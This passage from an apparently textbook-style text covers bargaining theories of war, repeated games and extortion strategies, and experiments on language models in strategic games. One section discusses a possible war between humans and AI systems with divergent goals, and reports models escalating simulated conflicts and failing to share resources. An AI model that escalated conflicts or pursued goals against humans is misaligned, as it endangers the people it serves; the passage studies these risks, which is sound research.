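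Fearon called this interval the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p and the costs of fighting are cA and cB, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement.

Several familiar explanations of war fail because they don't show what keeps states from a deal inside the bargaining range. If A holds only 0.4 of the territory, it expects to gain by fighting, but B would rather concede another 0.1 or 0.2 than fight. No world government stops states from attacking each other, but this doesn't explain why they would choose an option that leaves both worse off.

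The result depends on three assumptions. There is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. And the parties can divide the territory as finely as they like.

### Private information and the incentive to bluff

If both sides are optimistic about winning, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are dividing a prize worth 1, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. If A puts its chance of winning at 75%, it wants at least 0.65. If B puts A's chance at 50%, it will let A have at most 0.6. No deal satisfies both sides whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than the total cost of fighting.

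Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, argued that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, each side must know something the other doesn't. But then both could gain by sharing what they know, so the explanation also has to show why they don't.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan could not resolve the disagreement by announcing this, because Russia had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

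War can also break out when the two sides agree about the odds but one doesn't know the other's cost of fighting. Suppose A can seize any share of the territory, leaving B to accept the loss or fight. A knows that it would win with probability 0.6 at a cost of 0.1, but knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. A can avoid war by taking 0.6, but it gets the most on average, about 0.656, by taking 0.75, which leads to war 37.5% of the time. A faces the same trade-off as the seller who could make only one offer to a buyer with a hidden reservation price. If war would cost A 0.4 or more, A does best to take 0.6 and avoid war.

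Asking B wouldn't help, because B would claim to be ready for war just as a seller claims to have a high cost. Fearon proved that, at least in equilibria where A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says in cheap talk. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders had expected bluster from St Petersburg, and the warning had little effect on them.

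A costly signal, such as mobilising troops or staking a leader's reputation on a promise, can show resolve more convincingly because a less determined state would hesitate to send it. But that state would often hesitate because the signal could start a war. Independent verification would be safer if it could establish each side's strength without exposing its plans.

These cases illustrate the mechanism but do not test it. Fearon reported evidence against part of it. If hidden military strength mattered much, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that they are less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any crisis, although leaders often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that people's limited ability to analyse a complicated war might explain more of the disagreement about relative strength.

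Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, added that private information is a poor explanation for long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other well. Private information is also a poor explanation for Britain's path to war in 1939. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly what would satisfy its opponent always prefers to concede it, but Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

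### Promises that a shift in power would undo

Fearon's second explanation applies even if neither side has secrets. A deal may be good for both today but give one of them a reason to break it later.

Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 60% this year but will be 80% from next year onwards. A war would permanently settle who owns the territory and reduce each side's payoff by the equivalent of 0.1 a year. Each year counts 90% as much as the one before, and all the figures below are averages over the future, weighted this way.

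If B fights now, it gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it waits, A will demand 0.9 next year and every year after, because B would then get only 0.1 by fighting. The most A can offer to keep the peace is the whole territory this year. That gives B 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than 0.3, so B attacks. A would promise B a larger share in later years, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise.

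In general, let p1 and p2 be A's chances of winning now and later, δ the weight on next year, and k the yearly cost of war to B. Fighting now gives B 1 − p1 − k. The best peace A can offer gives it (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p2 − k). Fighting is better when

δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)k.

This is Fearon's condition, with the cost of war expressed per year. In the example, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.01. B fears the bargain it will have to accept later, even if A never attacks.

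The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rises by five percentage points a year, A can avoid war by giving B most of the territory during the change.

| Year | A's chance of winning | Value of fighting to B | B's share of the territory that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.30 | 75% |
| 2 | 65% | 0.25 | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 0.20 | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.15 | 60% |
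| 5 onwards | 80% | 0.10 | 10% |

Powell found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. The side that is growing stronger can credibly promise its rival at most everything available today plus the part of future benefits that it couldn't later take back by fighting. The rival fights if it can get more than this by fighting now. Powell showed that this must happen when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from avoiding war.

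In Powell's version of the example, war destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. B, the declining side, makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If B is patient enough, it fights when A's chance of winning is about to rise by an amount Δ for which Δ(1 − d) > d. With d at 0.2, the rise has to exceed 25 percentage points. If A's chance is now 60%, B gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 by fighting now. If A's chance is about to rise to 80%, B can later avoid war by giving A 0.64 and keeping 0.36, so it waits. If A's chance is about to rise to 90%, B would keep only 0.28, so it attacks. A rise from 60% to 80% leads to war in Fearon's model but not in Powell's, because B has more bargaining power after the shift in Powell's model.

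An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. Suppose A wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and 45% if B does. A will then hold back only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55, so no split satisfies both. Both would be better off giving A 0.6 if they could trust each other not to attack. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, since Europe's powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914, but it does narrow the range of deals that can last.

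Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the parties avoid war if each small concession changes the military balance only slightly. War can break out when conceding a single piece of land, such as a mountain pass, would change the balance abruptly.

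In Powell's last mechanism, the two sides may fight because deterring each other costs more than a war would. If they share a total of 1 a year and each must spend 0.15 on arms to deter the other, only 0.7 is left to divide. A war that destroys 0.2 leaves 0.8 for a winner who no longer needs an army. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Mutual disarmament would be better for both sides if each could trust the other to carry it out.

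An outside enforcer would solve all these problems. Without one, a rising state can sometimes benefit from giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating gains. Fearon thought that Germany's fear of Russia's growth made it more willing to risk war in 1914, but that this fear wasn't enough to cause the war.

### Stakes that the parties cannot divide

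In Fearon's third explanation, the parties cannot divide what they are fighting over. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain, and the throne could not be shared. If A must have all the territory or none, no possible division lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

Fearon thought it possible that indivisible issues cause war, but rarely found this explanation convincing. States can add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Nobody seems to have proposed alternating kings in Spain, but the obstacle was that the public would not have accepted it, rather than that the throne was impossible to share.

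Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose A and B hold a lottery that gives A the whole territory with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer the lottery beforehand. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing and could still get 0.5 by fighting. They lack a way to make the loser accept the result, such as the binding arbitration used in contract disputes.

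This argument is sound if the parties care only about who gets the prize and what they lose in the dispute. People who consider a site sacred may object to deciding who gets it by lottery, in which case the lottery is worth less to them than the calculation assumes.

### Leaders who gain from war

Powell also showed how war can result when a country's leaders have interests of their own. Suppose A's ruling faction gets 80% of whatever the country has and the opposition gets 20%. The rulers have a 50% chance of staying in power if they settle, but a 90% chance if they fight and win. War destroys a fifth of the territory's value, and A wins 60% of the time.

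A settlement that gives A a share x is worth 0.5x to the rulers, while war is worth about 0.355, so they refuse any share below 0.71. B will concede at most 0.68, so the two sides fight, although any share above 0.48 would leave A as a whole better off than war. The opposition would like to promise the rulers a larger share after a change of government, but it has the same difficulty as a rising state in making the promise credible.

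A further objection, from *War Is in the Error Term*, is that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out depends partly on chance. Secrets and unenforceable promises are always present in international politics, yet most disputes end without fighting. Fearon accepted that his general causes could not distinguish one crisis from another, but replied that modeling each mechanism could reveal what makes the difference, such as how quickly power shifts.

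### Applying the theory to AI systems

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) applied Fearon's theory to AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clifton adapted Powell's lottery into a simulated war. If both sides trust a simulator that shows side A winning 60% of the time, they can let a single run decide who gets the territory. This leaves private information and commitment as the more plausible causes of conflict. Clifton also warned that AI systems may not behave like the rational agents in these models.

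Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define conflict more broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction where a Pareto improvement was possible. This covers wars, lawsuits, overfishing and failed sales. They point out that agents loyal to their principals can still conflict because their principals want different things. More capable agents won't necessarily avoid conflict either, since they still have an incentive to hide information.

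Software might make private information easier to verify. Japan could not prove its strength in 1904 without exposing its plans. An AI inspector could, in principle, examine both armies, report only the odds of victory and delete everything else. Hammond and colleagues note that people cannot reliably promise to forget what they have seen, while an AI system might be able to. They also cite a theoretical result by DiGiovanni and Clifton that parties can reach new efficient agreements if they can reveal information on condition that it won't be used against them. Both sides would still have to check that the inspector was running the agreed software.

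Other features of AI may make information problems worse. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers a conflict between humans and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and different goals from ours. He argues that the two sides would probably disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently from people.

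Binding contracts could help prevent conflict caused by shifts in power. Suppose a firm's rival will soon have a much better AI system. The firm has less reason to start a price war today if the two can sign a lawful market-sharing or licensing deal that covers the coming years and that a court will enforce. Agents might also bind themselves through their code. But Hammond and colleagues warn that the law on AI agents' contractual obligations is underdeveloped, and that a tool for making promises credible can also make threats credible. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a threat is more credible when nobody can intervene, but a false alarm is then more dangerous too.

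Transparency has mixed effects too. Clifton notes that close monitoring can reveal a rival's attempt to build a doomsday device before it is finished. But transparency can also encourage dangerous commitments, because a party has less reason to make one that the other side can't see.

Rapid progress in AI could create the sudden shifts in power that can lead to war in the models. Goldstein argues that new abilities may appear abruptly and that AI systems may improve themselves, and he proposes capping increases in capability. The yearly table shows why a slower pace could help even if the final balance of power is the same. But a more capable AI system creates this danger only if it gives one side a large advantage in the conflict itself and the other side sees the change coming in time to act. If both sides' systems improve together, their relative power may hardly change.

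These explanations are theoretical. The experiments that Hammond and colleagues cite show AI agents failing to cooperate, but they don't establish why. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on sharing a fishery, a pasture and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In another 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight simulated countries, and all five models escalated conflicts even when peaceful options were available. These models are now old. An agent can also overfish or escalate because it reasons badly, even if no agent is hiding information or breaking a promise.

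## Repeated dealings, retaliation and extortion

Like a rising state, trading partners with no court to enforce their agreements struggle to make believable promises, but many keep their word because they expect to need each other again. The prospect of future dealings can also help one partner take an unfair share.

### Retaliation in place of a contract

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both play grim trigger, which means each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Let δ be the discount factor, so a point in the next round is worth δ points now.

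A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. The discount factor can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. Two players who don't discount the future at all can therefore sustain cooperation if each round has at least a 50% chance of leading to another.

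For the threat of retaliation to sustain cooperation, the players must not know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round 10, neither can punish the other for defecting in that round, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in round 9, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every round back to round 1.

The owner and the buyer from the earlier sale could use the same kind of retaliation. Suppose they trade a similar item every month at $80, and either will stop trading for good if the other cheats. Each gains $20 a month if both keep to the deal. An owner who takes the money and keeps the item gains $80 once, so the owner has no reason to cheat if their discount factor is at least 0.75. A buyer who takes the item without paying gains $100, so the buyer's discount factor must be at least 0.8.

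These thresholds depend on the price. At $90, the owner needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to stay honest, but the buyer needs at least 0.9. An owner who bargains harder therefore gives the buyer more reason to cheat. If they have the same discount factor and it is below about 0.77, no price keeps both honest.

### The folk theorem

If both discount factors are 0.9, retaliation can support any price from $66.67 to $90. As the parties become more patient, this range approaches the whole interval from $60 to $100. Retaliation can enforce a price within the range, but the parties still have to choose one.

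This is an example of the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can give them any average payoffs that they could reach together, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always defecting.

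Many of these equilibria are unequal. Suppose B always cooperates while A defects in every second round, and any departure from this pattern leads both to defect forever. A then averages 4 points per round and B averages 1.5. This is still more than the 1 point per round B would get from mutual defection, so B keeps to the pattern if its discount factor is above about 0.84.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (*CoopEval*, 2026) prove a version of the folk theorem with grim-trigger strategies. Patient players can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to some equilibrium of the one-round game by threatening to switch to that equilibrium permanently if anyone deviates. But they point out that everyone defecting in every round is still an equilibrium too. An outcome that is good for the players also need not be good for anyone else, since rival sellers can use the same threats to keep prices high.

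### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments to study how to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. People submitted computer programs, and each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 rounds. The second had 63 entries, and the players did not know how long each match would last. According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, which ranged from 63 to 308 rounds and averaged 151.

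Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both of Axelrod's tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent. It won because it scored very well with cooperative programs and lost little to the others. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not aim to outscore its opponent, and it was simple.

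Knight and colleagues restored the surviving code for Axelrod's second tournament and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which resembled tit-for-tat but could escape from cycles of retaliation, won another 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so a different entry might have won by chance.

The winner also depends on which programs enter. Suppose the field contains only tit-for-tat, programs that always cooperate and programs that always defect, and the matches are long. Tit-for-tat averages about 3 points per round against itself and the cooperators, and about 1 against the defectors. A defector averages 5 against the cooperators and about 1 against everyone else. The defectors therefore win if there are more unconditional cooperators than tit-for-tat players.

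Tit-for-tat faced an unusually favourable set of opponents in Axelrod's tournaments, as Knight and colleagues found when they added newer strategies. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and the trained strategies won standard tournaments against the whole collection. But a strategy trained on one collection may do less well against another. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of environment.

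### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat has trouble with accidents, such as a late payment that looks like a refusal to pay. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. Even if mistakes are rare, over a long enough game the two average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they each chose every move by tossing a coin.

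Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. If it forgives 10% of defections, two players using it return to cooperation about ten rounds after a mistake. But with these payoffs, an opponent could exploit a player who forgave more than a third of defections, averaging more than 3 points by defecting every other round.

Another successor is called win-stay, lose-shift. It repeats its last move after getting 5 or 3 and changes it after getting 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. The strategy also exploits players that always cooperate, because after one accidental defection it gets 5 and keeps defecting. It does badly against a player that always defects, because it cooperates every second round and averages only half a point per round. In evolutionary simulations in the early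 1990s, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that generous tit-for-tat could displace tit-for-tat, and later that win-stay, lose-shift could do better still.

### Press and Dyson's extortion strategies

Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' scores nearly equal, whatever the other player does. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that equally simple strategies can enforce an unequal relationship between the scores.

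Suppose X and Y play a very long match, and X looks only at the previous round. Let p1, p2, p3 and p4 be X's chances of cooperating after both cooperated, only Y defected, only X defected, and both defected, respectively. Let v1, v2, v3 and v4 be the fractions of rounds with these results, in the same order.

X cooperates in a fraction v1 + v2 of the rounds. We can also work out how often X cooperates from its strategy, which gives p1v1 + p2v2 + p3v3 + p4v4. In a long match the two figures must agree, so

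(p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4 = 0.

This equation holds however Y plays, and X controls all four numbers that multiply the fractions. Suppose X wants its gain to be three times Y's, where a player's gain is its payoff minus the mutual-defection payoff of 1. For each kind of round, X can set the multiplier in proportion to its own gain in that round minus three times Y's gain.

| Previous round | X's gain above 1 | Y's gain above 1 | X's gain minus 3 × Y's | Divided by 26 | X's chance of cooperating next |
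|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| Only Y defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only X defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equation now requires X's gain minus three times Y's gain to average zero over the match. If sX and sY are the average scores, then

sX − 1 = 3(sY − 1).

(Dividing by 26 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, as would any number from 13 upwards.) Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies because their own proof makes a determinant in the formula for the scores equal to zero.

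If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. X averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, or about 1.91. These are gains of 2.73 and 0.91 over the 1 that each would get if Y always defected, so X gets three quarters of the total gain. Y cannot do better against this strategy, even by remembering more past rounds.

The number 3 is the extortion factor, and X could choose a larger one. As the factor grows, X's best possible score approaches 4.33 but Y's approaches 1, so Y has less reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1 the players score equally, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce this. X can also hold Y's average score at any level between 1 and 3, though it cannot fix its own.

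Press and Dyson simulated a player Y that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy to raise its score, while player X used a fixed extortion factor of 5. In all ten of the runs they show, Y reached the maximum it could get against X, 1.59, while X got 3.94. An AI agent trained by trial and error against an opponent with a fixed strategy could likewise learn to give in, because giving in would raise its reward at each step.

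If Y thinks about its opponent, it may refuse to cooperate. Y then loses 0.91 points a round and X loses 2.73, so X may lower its demands. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. If X has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing won't change X's demands, so X's advantage depends on commitment, as it does with a one-shot threat.

### When extortion pays

An extortioner does badly against another extortioner. If each enforces a gain three times the other's, the only gain that satisfies both is zero, so both get 1. When others copy a successful extortioner, extortioners meet each other more often and lose their advantage. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion has better prospects when the two players come from separate populations. For example, buyers who copy each other's methods but trade only with sellers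 would never face their own strategy. Extortioners could also avoid fighting each other if they could tell who they were playing. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), zero-determinant strategies that recognise each other can be evolutionarily stable and still exploit other players.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a generous kind of zero-determinant strategy spreads in evolving populations. A generous player never outscores its opponent, and it scores lower than its opponent whenever it gets less than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Two generous players both get that full payoff. In simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy more successful strategies, play moved from extortion to generosity.

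In a large population, a generous zero-determinant strategy can resist replacement by any other strategy only if its shortfall is less than about twice its opponent's. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all strategies that remember only the previous round, populations spent over 100 times longer near these robust strategies than expected by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift did well but was not fully robust.

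People resist extortion even when the extortioner's strategy never changes. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without being told what they were playing against. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and two were generous. All four rewarded full cooperation.

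The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners and 67.7% against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program. The extortioners outscored their partners but earned less than the generous programs. The strongest extortioner earned €0.192 a round, compared with €0.237 for the most generous program.

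A student who cooperated 10% less against the strong extortioner also lost money, about €0.011 a round, while costing the program €0.029. Some students may not have realized that cooperating would earn them more. But the generous programs were just as complicated and gave similar incentives, so a dislike of unfairness probably explains much of the difference in cooperation.

Later experiments show that this resistance depends on the circumstances. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which people played a longer game against an opponent they knew was a computer. The extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. People may see no point in punishing a machine, which would matter if they were bargaining with AI agents.

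Unequal power also makes extortion more profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace a partner. The threat of replacement works like an outside option that only one side has. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 behaved like extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the others with this power, while the extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents.

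Incentives to win can have a similar effect. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous ones, and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus for being competitive. A principal may create the same incentive if it judges its agent by whether the agent beat the other side instead of by how much the agent earned.

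When people choose their own strategies, some try to extort. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that these players succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

### Early language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five early models play ten-round games with each other and with simple programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. Both sides knew that there were ten rounds, so backward induction leads to defection.

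GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes. But when they told it that the other player would defect exactly once, it defected in every round. It also did poorly when two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different options. With a partner that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they matched only half the time. Asking it to predict its partner's move before choosing improved coordination.

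Other early models were much more lenient. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical human player.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond to the chance of future rounds. They ran seven tournaments with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most tournaments had two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, more successful players became more common. The prompts gave the chance that the match would end after each round.

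| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Retaliation can sustain mutual cooperation when the chance of another round is at least 50%, as it was in the first two cases but not the third. Gemini's behaviour fits this threshold well. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the third case, where cooperation was most dangerous, and had disappeared from that tournament by the third phase. In the same tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and the other 8 were a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so chance may have affected which players survived.

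### Tests of models from 2025 and 2026

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of Gemini models as ruthless and OpenAI models as trusting no longer holds in general. GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, but its successors GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

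Gemini was still sensitive to the future. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round 9, then never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, when the other player could no longer punish it for defecting. Human players usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in that round. This could make Claude a more reliable partner, but its principal would lose out to an opponent that waited until the last round to defect.

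Whether newer models are as unforgiving as GPT-4 is less clear. Immediately after a defection, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3%. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both always defect at that point, and differ only in what they do once the other player starts cooperating again. These figures do not measure that, so they are not enough to support Affonso's comparison of Claude to tit-for-tat and Gemini to grim trigger. The figures for individual models are also imprecise, because the strongest models played each fixed opponent only once per game.

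Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in single-round and repeated games. In single-round games, all the recent models almost always defected, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, they achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% in single-round games. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned more, the share achieved in repeated games rose to 99%, but cooperation in single-round games became even rarer.

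Retaliation was much less effective when partners changed every round. Even with information about each new partner's past behaviour, the models achieved only 23–32% of the possible gain. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

Claude defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games but cooperated in the last round of Affonso's. One likely reason for the difference is that Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. How researchers ask for a decision may also matter. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote complete strategies in advance instead of choosing each move, and 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt favoured cooperation.

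A model's past behaviour is a poor guide to how its successor will treat the same partners. If a firm replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 Mini in its purchasing agent, the agent would go from cooperating about half the time to about 6% of the time, based on Affonso's figures. The firm's suppliers might retaliate before it noticed the change.

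## Negotiating through a representative

In a negotiation, a principal can sometimes do better with an agent that has different goals, or one that lacks the authority to give the answer the principal would give. By contrast, a firm that replaces its purchasing agent normally wants the new one to share its goals.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling noted that a principal can give an agent instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side. A messenger sent too far away to receive new orders before the deadline cannot concede, even if the principal wants to. A representative with its own interests can have the same effect. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver who settles an accident claim privately, because the company has to protect its reputation for the next claim. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions salespeople, lawyers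 and sports agents as representatives that players use strategically in practice.

### A floor of $90

Suppose the owner would accept $60, the buyer would pay $100, and two ordinary agents would settle at $80. The owner instead orders its agent to refuse any price below $90, shows the order to the buyer's side, and stays out of reach until the talks end. The buyer's agent can pay $90 and gain $10, or make no deal and gain nothing. It pays, and the owner, who would have accepted $80 in person, gains $30 instead of $20.

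The order can backfire if the owner has misjudged the buyer. If the buyer's reservation price is $85, the sale fails, whereas ordinary agents would have split the difference at $72.50. An owner who thinks the reservation price is either $100 or $85 should set the $90 floor only if the chance that it is $100 is above about 56%.

The buyer can do the same, but if its agent has orders to refuse any price above $70, no price satisfies both agents and the principals lose the whole $40. The principals are now playing the earlier game of Chicken, with the same payoffs, when they choose between an ordinary agent and a tough one. Milder orders leave them with the same problem. Setting a floor and a ceiling is like claiming shares of the $40, so the principals still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

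### Agents with false preferences

A principal can also give its agent false information and let it bargain normally. If the owner's agent believes the item is worth $80 to the owner, and the agents split the difference between their limits, the price is $90. If the buyer's agent also believes the item is worth only $80 to the buyer, the price returns to $80. But if the buyer had told its agent $75, no price would have seemed worthwhile to both agents, and they would not have reached a deal.

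In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied a kind of false report that does not cause negotiations to break down. Two parties each report how their utility depends on money, then divide a sum by Nash's rule. In the earlier example, A's utility rose in proportion to money and B was averse to risk, so A got $66.67 of the $100. If B sends an agent that bargains as though B, like A, were indifferent to risk, the agents split the money equally and B gets $16.67 more.

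Nash's bargaining rule gives the more cautious party a smaller share of the money. Crawford and Varian showed that reporting indifference to risk is therefore a dominant strategy, provided that neither party can claim to enjoy risk. Both parties report indifference and split the money equally, whatever their real attitudes to risk. A cautious party can thus avoid this disadvantage by sending an agent that is not cautious.

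### Visible and secret contracts

Visible contracts with agents can also support cooperation. Suppose two principals face the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pays its agent only if both agents make the same choice, and pays slightly more if both cooperate. The agents see each other's contracts before they move. If one principal sends an ordinary agent instead, that agent will defect, so the other agent will defect too and each principal will get 1. With the matching contracts each principal can get 3, so neither gains by switching.

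In this simple version, two agents with matching contracts might still both defect. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves the stronger result that, for any Pareto-optimal outcome of a game, there are contracts that make it the only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome of the game between agents, provided the contracts are common knowledge. In the sale, every price from $60 to $100 is Pareto-optimal, so the principals cannot use this result to predict the price.

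If contracts are secret, a principal can promise a matching agent, send one that defects, and get a payoff of 5. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a secret contract cannot commit a principal to anything if everyone knows both that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating the agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

For example, suppose the buyer's agent in the sale makes a final offer of $61. The only effect of a secret floor of $90 would be to make the owner lose a gain of $1. The owner therefore has no reason to set one, so the buyer has no reason to expect one. The owner's agent can claim that it has no authority to accept less than $90, but an agent with full authority could make the same claim.

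Katz thought that his conditions would usually fail. When they fail, terms that a principal writes only to motivate an agent, or to share risk with it, can commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a dealer might keep its salespeople working hard by paying them a commission only on revenue above $75 per item. A salesperson would gain nothing from a sale at $70 and might not bother to complete it. A buyer who knows how dealers usually pay their staff can predict this without seeing the contract.

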